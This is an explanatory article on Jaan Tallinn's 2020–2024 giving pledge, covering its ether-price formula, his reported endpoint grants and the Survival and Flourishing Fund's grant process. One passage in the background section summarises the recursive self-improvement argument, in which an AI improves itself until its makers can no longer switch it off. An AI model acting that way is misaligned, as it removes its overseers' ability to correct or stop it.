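# Jaan Tallinn's 2020–2024 philanthropy pledge and its minimum annual giving commitment

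## Who made the pledge and what it promised

In February 2020, Jaan Tallinn publicly pledged to give away a minimum amount of money each year from 2020 to 2024. Tallinn, an Estonian programmer who helped build Skype and became a major funder of AI safety work, announced the pledge on LessWrong, an online forum where people had long discussed the dangers of advanced AI. Tallinn wrote in *Jaan Tallinn's 2024 Philanthropy Overview* (2025) that each year's minimum was 20,000 times that year's lowest price of ether, the currency of the Ethereum blockchain.

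Tallinn measured his giving against that minimum in endpoint grants, which are counted when the money reaches an organisation that does the work rather than one that passes it on. Much of his giving in those years went through the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), a "virtual fund" that collects and evaluates applications and recommends to donors, chiefly Tallinn, which grants to make.

### Tallinn's background

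Tallinn became known for his work on Kazaa, a file-sharing program of the early 2000s, and then on Skype, which used similar technology for internet calls. Kahn (2020), in *He's worried A.I. may destroy humanity*, calls him a co-founder of Skype and one of its first engineering hires. Estonian World's *Estonian tech pioneer Jaan Tallinn named to the TIME100 Philanthropy list* (2026) describes him as one of the founding engineers, which is probably safer. He invested his Skype money in other technology start-ups, including DeepMind, a London AI company that Google later bought, and then Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. He has therefore owned stakes in companies that build advanced AI while funding research into its risks.

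He also helped found two organisations that study existential risks, meaning threats to humanity's survival or long-term prospects. He founded the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at the University of Cambridge with the philosopher Huw Price and the astronomer Martin Rees. The other organisation, the Future of Life Institute, started in Cambridge, Massachusetts. Kahn reports that by 2020 Tallinn was a prominent donor to Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and had given to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley organisation that works on making smarter-than-human AI safe.

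Kahn traces Tallinn's worry about AI to his time as an early investor in DeepMind. In 2018, Tallinn traced it to Eliezer Yudkowsky's posts on the blog *Overcoming Bias*, especially the idea of recursive self-improvement, which the mathematician I. J. Good had put forward in 1965. According to that argument, an AI system that can improve its own design may do so repeatedly, and fast enough that its makers can no longer switch it off. Tallinn's account deserves more weight because it is first-hand and identifies specific texts. By 2018 he had also become less sure that this was the only way things could go wrong. He gave some probability to a slower course, in which machines become better planners than people and this makes the world unstable. He also ranked engineered biology close behind AI as a danger.

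In the same conversation, he explained why he had started to give more. He thought it quite likely that the human economy would not survive the arrival of human-level AI. If so, money unspent by then would be worth nothing, and a donor who wanted to influence the outcome had to spend it beforehand. He said this half-jokingly, almost two years before the pledge, and was not discussing a pledge at the time. But an annual minimum suits a donor who reasons this way much better than a promise to leave money in a will.

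### How he gave before 2020

For about a decade, Tallinn had given informally. He gave seed money to people who seemed capable and wanted to reduce existential risk, and if they stayed and did good work, he gave them more. He estimated that he had funded between ten and twenty organisations and projects this way. This was hard to do at a larger scale, and around 2017 he looked for an institution that could do it for him.

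Tallinn found the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI), a US charity that provides services to university groups working on existential risk. Andrew Critch, a mathematician and AI researcher, founded it in 2017. Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative* dates the start of BERI's grants programme to September 2017, with $100,000 each for MIRI and the Future of Life Institute. That December, Tallinn donated about $5 million to the programme. Over the following months, BERI gave $800,000 to the Center for Applied Rationality, a Berkeley organisation that teaches reasoning skills, to help it buy a permanent venue. BERI also gave the centre $100,000 towards rebuilding LessWrong, where Tallinn later published his pledge.

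In the terms Tallinn later used for his accounts, the $5 million was regranting, meaning money given to an organisation that then makes grants to others. The programme's $800,000 payment to the Center for Applied Rationality in January 2018, the month after his donation, was an endpoint grant. Adding the two together would probably count some of the same dollars twice.

Tallinn remarked in 2018 that he could not easily give BERI more, because his share of its funding would become too large, and that it would help if other donors joined him. The following summer, BERI announced that it planned to pass its part in Tallinn's grants to charities on to "one or more other teams and/or processes". Griffes (2019), in *[Link] BERI handing off Jaan Tallinn's grantmaking*, copied the statement to the Effective Altruism Forum on 27 August. Critch would oversee the change and would probably go on advising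 Tallinn independently, and BERI understood that Tallinn would keep funding grants to reduce existential risk by other routes. The statement did not cover grants to individuals, some of which BERI meant to keep. BERI gave no reason for the decision in the statement, so any link to Tallinn's remark about his share of its funding is a guess.

The successor, SFF, appeared within two weeks. On 9 September, *Survival and Flourishing Fund grant applications open until October 4th* (Habryka, 2019) described it as a new fund that was taking over a significant part of BERI's grantmaking. Habryka was helping to distribute the first open round, which was to total $1 million to $2 million. Only charities could receive the money, so a project without charitable status had to found a charity or find one to sponsor it. According to a reply under the post, sending money to individuals was much more complicated,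 both legally and in practice.

By its own account, the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) started in 2019 with a grant of about $2 million from BERI, which had received the money from Tallinn. Critch set up the fund with Tallinn's support and helped develop its S-process, which turns evaluators' estimates of the value of extra money into recommended grants. The donor and chief organiser were therefore the same as before, but the method of choosing grants had changed and other donors could now take part. SFF soon brought in another donor. MIRI's *May 2020 Newsletter* (2020) reported $340,000 in grants from SFF, which was by then working with both Tallinn and Jed McCaleb, a cryptocurrency entrepreneur.

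By the time of the pledge, the hand-over was nearly complete. On 28 January 2020, less than four weeks before Tallinn's announcement, Habryka (2020) wrote in *Survival and Flourishing grant applications open until March 7th* that SFF "has taken over most of the grantmaking" of BERI. That round was to distribute between $0.8 million and $1.5 million. For the next one, in December 2020, the Survival and Flourishing Fund estimated $2.5 million to $3 million in its *SFF-2020-H2 Grant Round Application Announcement* (2020). Together, the two rounds planned for the pledge's first year come to at most $4.5 million from all donors. Tallinn's minimum for 2021 alone turned out to be $14.4 million, a good deal more than the fund he had just helped to build was then distributing, though he did not know this when he made the pledge.

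### The announcement of February 2020

Jaan Tallinn announced the pledge in a one-sentence post, *Jaan Tallinn's Philanthropic Pledge*. He wrote, "For common knowledge, i've prepared a page explaining my philanthropic policies", and added that the page also made "a concrete commitment" for 2020–2024. The page was on his website, jaan.info. On GreaterWrong, an alternative interface to LessWrong, the post is dated 22 February 2020 and has 78 points from readers and one comment.

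"Common knowledge" is a term from game theory that LessWrong readers would have recognised. A fact is common knowledge in a group when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. Because the pledge was public, every possible recipient and every other donor can plan around it and expect the rest to do so too, whereas only the recipient could have planned around a private promise to one charity. A research group deciding whether to hire can assume that at least this much money will reach the field, though not that any of it will reach the group itself. Publicity also makes a promise harder to break. Tallinn didn't spell any of this out, but it is the natural reading of the phrase.

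The post has no dollar figure and no formula, so the best evidence for the rule is Tallinn's later reporting. Each year he posts an overview on LessWrong that restates the rule and compares his giving with the annual minimum. Tallinn (2022), in *Jaan Tallinn's 2021 Philanthropy Overview*, used a multiplier of 20,000 and the lowest ether price of the year, and three years later he did the same for 2024. These restatements are weaker evidence than the original text because he could have reworded the rule to suit himself, but there is little sign that he did. The rule stayed the same while ether's price moved a great deal, and he published each overview on the forum where he had made the promise, where readers could have compared it with the page.

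The only commenter on the announcement asked for a worked example of the S-process and suggested paying people to find flaws in it. The announcement does not mention the S-process, so the commenter had probably read about it among the giving policies on the page. If so, Tallinn was already presenting the S-process, SFF's method, as part of how he planned to give.

### What it fixed and what it left open

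The pledge set a minimum for each year, which was stricter than a five-year total because a donor who promises only a total can put off all the giving until the last year. Tallinn's overviews compared each year's grants with that year's minimum, so a delay would have been visible within months. The pledge also had a fixed end date, and in April 2025 Tallinn wrote that the 2024 results concluded "my 5-year donation pledge" and that his philanthropy would continue.

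Public reporting was part of the pledge in practice, though Tallinn did not promise it in the announcement. He posted an overview of each of the five years the following April or May, and introduced these overviews as follow-ups to the 2020 pledge.

In the announcement and the overviews for 2021 and 2024, Tallinn calls his promise a "pledge" and a "commitment" and uses no stronger term. He mentions no contract, no money set aside in advance and no outside body to check his figures. He also names no circumstances that would have released him, such as a crash in his own wealth, though the page may have included more on exceptions. Judging by the posts, the pledge was a promise backed by Tallinn's reputation, and he counted the donations himself.

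Tallinn's pledge set an amount but did not commit any of it to a particular organisation or cause, so he could choose who received the money. His published priorities gave applicants some idea of what he was looking for. The Survival and Flourishing Fund still refers applicants to that list, but its assessors may support work outside it.

The posts do not commit him to giving through a particular channel either. SFF was the obvious one, but he also gave directly. Kahn found in company filings that in March 2020, a month after the announcement, Tallinn gave 50 bitcoins, then worth about $316,000, to Faculty, a London AI company. His investment firm held just under 9% of its shares. It was his second cryptocurrency gift to the company, after 350 ether in January 2018. The money paid for research on making present-day AI systems fair, private, robust and explainable. Tallinn defended this work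 by arguing that techniques for understanding today's systems might make smarter ones safer too. Two years before the bitcoin gift, he had said that he gave almost entirely to nonprofits, because an organisation that pursues both profit and the public good has to trade one against the other. It is unclear whether he counted the Faculty gift towards his minimum for 2020, and it would be a borderline case because it was a donation to a business he partly owned.

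Tallinn did not promise any share of his wealth. Kahn cites an estimate by another business publication that put his fortune at $900 million in 2019. The 2021 minimum of $14.4 million is about 1.6% of that figure. The comparison is rough, because he held most of his wealth in cryptocurrency and its value changed enormously between those two years. The annual minimum also moved with the cryptocurrency market, since it depended on the price of ether.

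## How the annual minimum was calculated from the price of ether

Tallinn's rule for each year's minimum was a single multiplication:

annual minimum = 20,000 × the lowest dollar price of one ether in that calendar year

For 2021, Tallinn put the lowest price of ether at $718.11. Multiplying that by 20,000 gives $14,362,200, which he rounded to $14.4 million. The minimum was a dollar amount, and he did not say that he had to pay it in ether.

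The rule set a minimum in dollars based on the year's lowest ether price, rather than committing Tallinn to give 20,000 ether a year. That many coins were worth $14.4 million only at the bottom of the 2021 market, probably in the first days of January. Ether had ended 2020 at $744.99 on Coinbase Pro, a large American exchange, and by May it was above $4,000. The table also multiplies other prices from that period by 20,000. Apart from Tallinn's own figure, they are Coinbase Pro prices at 4 p.m. New York time.

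| Price used | Dollars per ether | 20,000 times that price |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest of 2021, as Tallinn gave it | $718.11 | $14.4 million |
| Average, October 2020 to September 2021 | $1,867.44 | $37.3 million |
| 30 September 2021 | $2,992.38 | $59.8 million |
| 12 May 2021 | $4,089.92 | $81.8 million |
| 1 November 2021 | $4,367.75 | $87.4 million |

The twelve-month average includes the last quarter of 2020, when ether was still cheap, so the average for calendar 2021 was higher. Ether's highest price in 2021 was at least its price on 1 November. Tallinn reported $22 million of endpoint grants for 2021, well above the $14.4 million he owed but well below every other figure in the last column.

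Tallinn's 2024 giving would also have fallen short if the pledge had used ether's closing price for the year. Ether ended 2024 at $3,340.40, according to Grayscale's *Form 10-K* (2025), the annual report of a fund that holds ether. At that price, the minimum would have been $66.8 million, and Tallinn reported giving $51 million. He kept the pledge in both years because it used the lowest price. These figures don't show that he would have broken a stricter pledge, since he might have given more or chosen a smaller multiplier at the outset.

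### What follows from using the lowest price

If ether starts a year at $1,000, the minimum for that year can't exceed $20 million, because the year's lowest price can't be higher than $1,000. If ether then falls to $700 in April, the limit drops to $14 million and stays there even if the price recovers to $3,000 by the summer. Only a new low can reduce it further. The minimum becomes final at the end of 31 December.

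Ether trades around the clock, so the price at the end of one year is also the price at the start of the next. Tallinn therefore knew each New Year's Eve roughly the most he could owe for the coming year. At the end of 2020, the ceiling for 2021 was 20,000 × $744.99, or $14.9 million. The final figure was about half a million dollars lower, because ether's price barely fell before it rose sharply.

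A fall in the price can therefore lower the minimum for the same year, while a rise can only raise the minimum for a later year, if at all. Ether's rise during 2021, more than fivefold by November, added nothing to the minimum for 2021. It could raise the minimum for 2022, but only to the extent that the price stayed higher throughout that year. A crash in the last week of December would cut the year's minimum even if the donor had been far richer for the previous fifty-one weeks and the price recovered within days.

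Taxes and fees aside, a donor who owns ether can always meet the year's minimum by selling 20,000 coins. He would need to sell all 20,000 only at the year's lowest price, and fewer at any higher price. At the price of 30 September 2021, about 4,800 ether would have covered the whole $14.4 million minimum. Setting aside 100,000 ether at the start would have covered all five years. That amount was worth $12.8 million at the end of 2019, when ether stood at $127.86. Anyone who held that much ether and kept it could have made this pledge with almost no risk of being unable to honour it, though Tallinn mentioned no such reserve.

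The rule also gives a donor who wants to give only the minimum a reason to wait until late December, when he can see almost exactly what he owes. If he gives earlier and the price then falls, he will have given more than he had to. This probably had little effect on Tallinn, who gave more than the minimum, but it is a weakness for anyone considering the same design.

### The minimum for 2020

Tallinn's overview of his 2020 giving includes no formula or ether price. He wrote only that he had made $4.3 million of endpoint grants, beating his minimum "by about 2x". Market prices can be used to test whether the later formula fits his figures.

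The lowest 4 p.m. price of ether on Coinbase Pro in 2020 was $110.29, on 16 March, when markets were falling at the start of the COVID-19 pandemic. Multiplying that price by 20,000 gives a minimum of $2.2 million, and Tallinn's giving of $4.3 million was 1.95 times that. The multiplier of 20,000 fits closely. A multiplier of 10,000 would have put his giving at almost four times the minimum, and 30,000 at only 1.3 times.

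The true low was probably somewhat lower than $110.29, since a price taken once a day can miss lows between readings. This makes little difference, because even a low of $95 would give a minimum of $1.9 million and a ratio of about 2.3, which someone might still round to two. A larger doubt is that a flat minimum of about $2 million for 2020 would fit Tallinn's remark just as well. But he used 20,000 for both 2021 and 2024 and never mentioned a change of rule, so the formula most likely applied from the beginning and gave a minimum of about $2.2 million for 2020.

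Ether's March low, 23 days after Tallinn announced the pledge, set his 2020 minimum at about $2.2 million. The price then rose almost sevenfold by 31 December. At that day's closing price, 20,000 ether were worth $14.9 million, more than three times what he gave in 2020. Under the same rule, his minimum for 2021 rose to $14.4 million.

He is very unlikely to have expected an increase of that size. Ether averaged $179.99 over the twelve months to September 2019, so 20,000 coins would have been worth $3.6 million. That is in the same range as both his 2017 donation to BERI and SFF's planned total for 2020. He probably picked a round number of coins worth roughly what he was already giving, but this is a guess based on these amounts.

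### Which price counts as the lowest

Different exchanges record different lows, and Tallinn did not say which exchange or index his 2021 and 2024 prices came from. Each dollar of difference in the low changes the minimum by $20,000.

The choice of exchange usually has little effect on the minimum. At the low of 16 March 2020, the price was $110.29 on Coinbase Pro and $114.54 on an index that combined several exchanges, a difference of $85,000 in a minimum of about $2.2 million. The gap is smaller in calmer conditions. On 6 September 2024, Grayscale recorded $2,220.15 on its main exchange and $2,221.82 on its index, a difference of about $33,000 in the minimum.

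The time of day at which the price is taken can matter more. The price on 6 September was the lowest in Grayscale's daily figures from 23 July to the end of 2024, and it would have set a minimum of $44.4 million. Tallinn used $2,100, which set the minimum at $42 million. Ether may have fallen to $2,100 between two of the daily readings, or earlier in the year, before Grayscale's fund began trading. His figure is plausible, but nobody can confirm it without knowing its source. He gave enough to meet either minimum.

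A looser definition could matter in a year when giving is closer to the minimum. A brief malfunction on one exchange can produce a price far below the rest of the market, and a donor who hasn't named his source in advance could choose that price. There is no sign that Tallinn did this. His low for 2021 is within 4% of the Coinbase Pro price at the end of 2020. He also could not easily have pushed the price down himself. Grayscale puts trading in ether at about $9.3 billion in the last 24 hours of 2024, so selling the full $42 million in one day would have been less than half a percent of that volume.

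### Why he may have tied the pledge to ether

Tallinn did not explain the link to the price of ether in the announcement or in his overviews for 2020, 2021 and 2024. The best clue comes from a November 2020 interview on another subject, in which he told Kahn that he kept most of his personal wealth in cryptocurrency. He was explaining why his gifts to Faculty were in coins rather than cash. If he had converted the coins first, he would have had to pay capital gains tax on their increase in value since he bought them, leaving him less to give.

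The tax explains why he gave coins, but he more likely measured the minimum in ether because promising dollars is risky when one's wealth is in something else. For example, his first gift to Faculty was 350 ether, worth about $434,000 in January 2018, or $1,240 each. By 14 December, the price on Coinbase Pro had fallen to $82.34. If he had promised the same dollar amount for that December and sold ether to pay it, he would have needed about 5,270 coins. With a minimum that falls along with the price of ether, he would never have to sell so much of his holdings at such a bad time.

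Tallinn has since written that the amount he gives is correlated with his net worth, and that his grants are limited by cryptocurrency prices and by how easily he can turn his assets into cash. Both remarks support this reading, but neither is about the pledge. It is also unclear how much of his cryptocurrency was ether. Kahn gives no breakdown, and the gifts to Faculty included bitcoin as well. If he held mainly bitcoin, the link to ether protected him only to the extent that the two currencies' prices moved together. His reason for choosing ether over bitcoin is unknown.

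When a donor gives coins directly, some of the price risk passes to the recipient. Kahn reports that Faculty's accountants had to look for someone who knew how to account for cryptocurrency. The company listed the coins as an intangible asset, so its accounts would reflect a large fall in price but not a rise. Faculty sold about $144,000 worth of ether between March 2019 and March 2020 and seemed content to hold most of the rest. A charity with salaries to pay could avoid the risk by selling the coins as soon as it receives them.

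### Compared with other kinds of pledge

Tallinn could instead have committed to a fixed sum in dollars, as he did after the pledge ended, when he promised at least $10 million to SFF's 2025 grant round. Recipients can plan around a fixed sum because they know it in advance, but the donor carries all the risk, which is considerable if his wealth is in cryptocurrency.

A pledge to give a percentage of wealth shifts the risk of investment losses to the recipients. *Billionaire philanthropists to give 5% of their annual wealth to charities* (Hadero, 2021) reported that in April 2021 the former hedge fund executive John Arnold and his wife Laura promised to give away 5% of their wealth every year. They were the first billionaires to join a campaign by the advocacy group Global Citizen, and their minimum rate matches the one US private foundations must pay out to keep their tax exemption. This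 kind of pledge protects a donor better than Tallinn's rule does, because the amount owed depends on everything the donor owns. Under Tallinn's rule, if ether rose while the rest of his investments collapsed, he would owe more while becoming poorer.

It would also have cost him much more, at least at first. Five percent of the $900 million fortune that Kahn cites for 2019 is $45 million a year, about twenty times his minimum for 2020 and three times his minimum for 2021.

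The ether rule was awkward for recipients. On 1 January they could work out a ceiling for the year's minimum but had no guaranteed floor, and the figure could only fall during the year. In February 2020 a charity could not have known whether the pledge would bring its field $2 million a year or $20 million. Tallinn could have fixed this by using the previous year's lowest price, which would have settled each minimum before the year began, but he would then have had to pay it even if ether crashed in January. Recipients as a group did well out of the rule he chose, though this was luck, as the price of ether could have fallen instead of rising. The minimum for 2021 alone was more than five years of giving would have totalled if each year's minimum had been the end-2019 price of 20,000 ether.

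The rule's clearest advantage is that outsiders can check it. Anyone with a price chart can work out Tallinn's minimum to within a few percent, although checking whether he met it is harder because that depends on which grants he counted. Checking a promise to give 5% of wealth would require a yearly valuation of private companies, property and coins, which few rich people publish. The Giving Pledge, which the Arnolds had also signed, is even harder to check. Signatories undertake to give away most of their wealth during their lifetimes or in their wills, so it is hard to show that a living donor has failed to meet it. Fortune (2025) reported that the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, had called the Giving Pledge "very amorphous" and that Melinda French Gates, one of its founders, thought the signatories had not given enough.

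## What counted as giving and what Tallinn reported each year

Under the endpoint rule, money paid to a grantmaker should count only once it reaches someone who does the work. Whether Tallinn met his minimum depends partly on how strictly he applied this rule.

Suppose a donor gives $1 million to a grantmaking fund in November. The fund pays out $300,000 by the end of December and $600,000 the following year, and spends the other $100,000 on its own staff. Under the endpoint rule, the donor has given $300,000 in the first year and $600,000 in the second, and the staff costs never count. If the donor counted every transfer instead, the total would be $1.9 million, because $900,000 would be counted once when it entered the fund and again when it left.

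Endpoint counting also prevents a donor from meeting the annual minimum just by moving money into a donor-advised fund, which is an account at a charity. Donors get the tax deduction when they pay in but can recommend grants years later, so a working charity might not receive any of the money for a decade. Many American donors use these funds, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund itself has one at the Silicon Valley Community Foundation.

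The rule is hard to apply exactly when a grantmaker has several donors, as does the Long-Term Future Fund, which makes grants for work on humanity's long-term prospects. Bergal, Habryka and colleagues (2021) reported in *July 2021* that the fund had received $675,000 from Tallinn through SFF and had made grants of $982,469 to 18 recipients. Adding the two amounts gives almost $1.7 million, but counts up to $675,000 twice. Once the fund had pooled Tallinn's money with other people's, nobody could tell which of the 18 grants his money had paid for, or whether all of it had gone out by the end of the year.

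### The five overviews

The table's figures for 2021 to 2024 are Tallinn's own, except for the surplus and the ratio, which are calculated from them. The 2020 price and minimum are the estimates based on Coinbase Pro prices.

| Year | Lowest ether price | Annual minimum | Reported endpoint grants | Surplus | Giving ÷ minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | about $110 | about $2.2 million | $4.3 million | about $2.1 million | about 2 |
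| 2021 | $718.11 | $14.4 million | $22 million | $7.6 million | 1.53 |
| 2022 | $993.64 | $19.9 million | $23 million | $3.1 million | 1.16 |
| 2023 | $1,190.03 | $23.8 million | $44 million | $20.2 million | 1.85 |
| 2024 | $2,100.00 | $42 million | $51 million | $9 million | 1.21 |
| Total | | about $102.3 million | $144.3 million | about $42 million | 1.41 |

By his own count, Tallinn exceeded the minimum every year. The $42 million commitment he stated in the last overview was the minimum for 2024 alone, about two-fifths of what the pledge required over five years. Readers could easily mistake it for the size of the whole pledge, especially because his giving exceeded the five-year minimum by about the same amount.

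He came closest to missing the minimum in 2022, when he gave 16% more than required. His 2020 surplus was smaller in dollars, but he gave twice the minimum that year. Between 2021 and 2022, his giving rose by only $1 million, while the minimum rose by $5.5 million. His $23 million would have exactly met the 2022 minimum if ether's lowest price that year had been $1,150, and he would have had to give more if the low had been any higher. In 2024, the minimum again rose by more than his giving, $18.2 million compared with $7 million. His giving still met the minimum because it had been so far above it in 2023.

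None of the overviews carries a surplus forward, so Tallinn did not use the extra $20.2 million from 2023 to reduce what he owed for 2024.

### The adjustments he disclosed

Tallinn attached notes to several of these totals, and with margins as thin as the one for 2022 they could matter.

The clearest doubt about the total concerns regranting. In his overview for 2021, Tallinn wrote that the $22 million included $1.9 million for organisations that make grants to others, and that some of this probably did not belong in the total. He named the Long-Term Future Fund, the Effective Altruism Infrastructure Fund, Impetus Grants and "PPF", which is probably the Players Philanthropy Fund. Subtracting the whole $1.9 million leaves $20.1 million, still 40% above the minimum. This subtracts more than the rule requires, because regranted money should count when it reaches its final recipient, and some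 of it had probably done so by December. SFF's records also list the Players Philanthropy Fund as receiving money on behalf of named projects, including $979,000 for the Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters, which studies how to feed people after a global catastrophe. If Tallinn meant payments of that kind, the final recipient was already fixed when he made them.

The $1.9 million is lower than SFF's records suggest. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2021-H2 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2021) lists $1,417,000 from Tallinn for the Long-Term Future Fund and $699,000 for the Effective Altruism Infrastructure Fund. These total $2.1 million, not counting the $675,000 from earlier in the year or anything for the other two organisations. Tallinn therefore left some of these grants out of his 2021 total for regranters, most likely because he paid them in 2022.

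That would move the problem to 2022, the year he exceeded the minimum by the least. He reported $22.9 million for that year after administrative costs, about $3 million above the minimum. If the whole $2.1 million fell in 2022 and none of it counted, his total would drop to $20.8 million. Two organisations in SFF's 2022 rounds may also have passed money on, the Language Model Safety Fund ($582,000) and Longview Philanthropy ($150,000). Excluding those grants too would leave $20.1 million, about $0.2 million above the minimum. This calculation makes every assumption against him and gives him no credit for money the regranters paid out during 2022, including what he gave them in 2021. He probably still met the 2022 minimum, but 2022 is the only year in which a strict reading of the endpoint rule brings him close to missing it.

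Tallinn treated administrative costs differently from year to year. He mentioned none for 2020 or 2021. The $23 million for 2022 included about $0.1 million of them, and the $44 million for 2023 included $0.8 million for administration and software development. For 2024 he left such costs out of the $51 million and reported them separately, as $2.0 million for administration and "philanthropic software development". The 2024 method fits the endpoint rule best, since overhead is not a grant to anyone. Applying it throughout changes no result, but it lowers the 2023 figure to $43.2 million, so his giving grew by 18% between 2023 and 2024 rather than 16%. Removing the 2022 and 2023 costs and the regranted $1.9 million lowers the five-year total from $144.3 million to $141.5 million.

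When Tallinn published the 2024 results in April 2025, he mentioned that his endpoint grants between January and March had already passed $4 million, excluding some 2024 grants "that were slow to disburse". He evidently counted those late payments toward 2024, but he did not say how large they were. They could have been considerable, because the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024) places that year's main evaluation in the second half of the year. Tallinn's share of the grants from that round was $19.9 million. If he had counted only what he paid by 31 December, late payments of more than $9 million, or nearly half of that share, would have put him below the minimum.

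Counting strictly by payment date would also add money to 2024. In its round in the second half of 2023, SFF recommended $9.6 million in grants from Tallinn, and he may have paid some of that in early 2024. It would be wrong to mix the methods by counting late 2023 grants when he paid them and late 2024 grants when he awarded them, because the 2024 total would then include some of both. He may have changed methods, since his handling of the regranters in 2021 suggests that he counted by payment date at first, but the evidence is thin. At worst, some charities received money a few months after the year for which he counted it.

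### The project he never reported

Tallinn also noted in the 2021 overview, in April 2022, that its figures left out a substantial charitable project he had under way. He said he might report it retroactively "next year or in 2024", and thought this likely if the price of ether held, because he doubted that SFF's process could handle so much money by itself.

His overviews for 2022, 2023 and 2024 do not mention the large project outside SFF again. The fall in the price of ether is a good explanation. If ether had stayed above $3,000 throughout 2022, his minimum for that year would have been at least $60 million, more than two and a half times what he gave. The project would have been an obvious way to cover the difference. Instead, ether fell below $1,000, the minimum came to $19.9 million, and he no longer needed the project to keep his promise.

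He may also have included the money in a later total without labelling it. This would have made no difference in 2023, when his grants through SFF were enough to meet the minimum. In 2022, he would have needed the project's money to meet the minimum if it made up more than $3.1 million of the $23 million total. That seems unlikely, because he had described the project as a way to handle amounts too large for SFF, and there turned out to be no such amounts in 2022.

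The plan fits poorly with an annual pledge. If a donor can hold back a finished project and report it in whichever year he needs it, five yearly commitments become closer to a single five-year total. Tallinn announced this possibility in advance, so readers would have known what he was doing, and there is no sign that he used it.

### How far outsiders can check the figures

Tallinn named no auditor, but he published a list of individual donations on his website. *Jaan Tallinn's 2023 Philanthropy Overview* (Tallinn, 2024) linked to the list, and he updated the same page with each year's results. Anyone can add up such a list to check the total he announced, but that would not show that he made the payments.

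SFF's public table of recommended grants provides a second record. Adding up the rows in which the Survival and Flourishing Fund names Tallinn as the source, and taking only his part where he shared a grant with another donor, gives these totals:

| Year of the SFF round | Tallinn's grants in SFF's table | Annual minimum | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | $3.6 million | about $2.2 million | +$1.4 million |
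| 2021 | $18.4 million | $14.4 million | +$4.0 million |
| 2022 | $18.2 million | $19.9 million | −$1.7 million |
| 2023 | $29.7 million | $23.8 million | +$5.9 million |
| 2024 | $39.2 million | $42 million | −$2.8 million |
| Total | $109.1 million | about $102.3 million | +$6.8 million |

If Tallinn made all these grants in the year of their round, they were enough to meet the minimum in 2020, 2021 and 2023 without his other giving. Their total also exceeds the combined minimum for the five years. To meet the minimum in the other two years, he needed grants outside the table of at least $1.7 million in 2022 and at least $2.8 million in 2024. He reported $4.8 million more than the table contains for 2022 and $11.8 million more for 2024, so his claim holds if about a third of the extra in 2022 and a quarter in 2024 is valid.

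The table records recommendations, so it is limited as evidence of payment. In the 2021 announcement, the Survival and Flourishing Fund warned that some listed grants might not happen if they proved too difficult or slow to complete, and that others might appear later. One 2024 row, for $134,000, has "Pledged" in place of the receiving charity's name. Two others are identical, each listing $100,000 to the same person for the same work on computer hardware, and an outsider can't tell whether he received two grants or someone entered one twice. These amounts are far too small to affect any year's result.

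The larger grants don't always match either. Under the 2023 overview, a reader called Diziet complained that the donation page could not be sorted by size and posted the ten largest entries:

- The largest was $2.8 million for the Cooperative AI Foundation, a charity that supports research on cooperation involving AI systems. SFF's table has no such grant, so Tallinn presumably gave it directly.
- Next came $1,846,000 for a team at the Alignment Research Center that tested AI models for dangerous abilities. SFF's table has $3,247,000 for the same team.
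- The third, $1,733,000 for the Center for Applied Rationality, matches SFF's table to the dollar. The centre received it on behalf of Lightcone Infrastructure, the organisation that runs LessWrong.

SFF also recommended a grant of $2,028,000 to FAR AI, a research organisation. The grant would have come second in Diziet's ranking if Tallinn had paid it all at once in 2023. He may have paid this grant and the one to the Alignment Research Center in instalments, or partly in another year. Whatever the reason, SFF's rows do not match his list one for one, and a yearly total from SFF's table is only a rough guide to what he paid in that year.

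SFF's own donor-advised fund made about $1.1 million of grants in the 2020 rounds. SFF's founding money had come from Tallinn by way of BERI, so under the endpoint rule he could arguably have claimed part of these grants. Adding all of them to the $3.6 million under his own name gives $4.7 million, which is more than the $4.3 million he reported for 2020, so he can't have claimed the full $4.7 million.

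SFF is also not independent of Tallinn, who supported its creation and supplies most of its money. Statements from recipients are better evidence. Bergal and colleagues, for example, recorded $675,000 from Tallinn, which matches the amount in SFF's table for the first half of 2021. Inventing a grant would be risky because Tallinn's list names the recipients, and they could deny having received it. Outsiders would find it much harder to settle disputes over the year of a payment or over regranting, and those are the questions that could matter for 2022 and 2024.

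In the comments under the overviews, nobody disputed a total or accused Tallinn of missing a minimum. The closest any comment came to a correction was in 2021, when a reader objected to his writing "MM" for millions and another replied that this was normal in finance. Most comments thanked him or asked about his priorities. One asked why he had stopped funding the Longevity Research Institute, and he answered that he believed it had not applied to recent rounds.

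This silence is only weak support for his figures. Some of the people best placed to check them depended on his money. One comment under the 2024 results thanked him for helping to get the AI Futures Project started, and SFF's table shows $505,000 from him to that forecasting group that year. The overview for 2022, the year whose figures most needed checking, also attracted the least interest of the five. It has 64 points on the page where Tallinn announced the pledge, compared with 227 for the 2024 overview.

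## How the money moved through the Survival and Flourishing Fund, and giving since 2024

Based on SFF's grant table, a little under two-thirds of the $144.3 million Tallinn reported for the pledge years went through the S-process, SFF's method for turning evaluators' estimates into recommended grants.

### From application to payment

Applicants to the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) fill in one form, which enters them for the next round and requests a speculation grant. This is a quick early grant from a "speculator", one of the individuals to whom SFF has given a budget. According to *SFF's Speculation Grants Program*, there were about 40 speculators in February 2025, with a combined budget of roughly $20 million, up from $4 million at the start. A speculator can approve a grant within a week of the request. Even applicants in no hurry want a speculation grant, because SFF guarantees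 a place in the main evaluation only to those that have one. This is probably why so many applicants in the 2024 round had speculation grants of just $10,000 or $20,000.

A speculation grant works as an advance. If the evaluators later recommend more than the applicant has already received, Tallinn owes the applicant the difference. Otherwise, he owes nothing more. In 2024, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, an advocacy group, received $1,120,000 early. The evaluators recommended $1,621,000, which left $501,000 to pay. A laboratory at the Australian National University received $480,000 early, but the evaluators recommended only $32,000, so it kept the advance and received nothing more.

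A grant like that one reduces the speculator's budget. In SFF's example, a speculator, Alice, starts with $200,000 and recommends a $50,000 grant. The evaluators later judge that grant to be worth as much as $33,000 spent at the round's best opportunity. Tallinn sets the refill rate, here three times the judged value, so Alice gets $99,000 back and ends with $249,000. If the evaluators had judged the grant worthless, she would have had $150,000 left. The budget is an entry in a spreadsheet, and Alice never receives any of it herself. The scheme rewards speculators for predicting what the evaluators will like, so an early grant and a later recommendation are not fully independent opinions.

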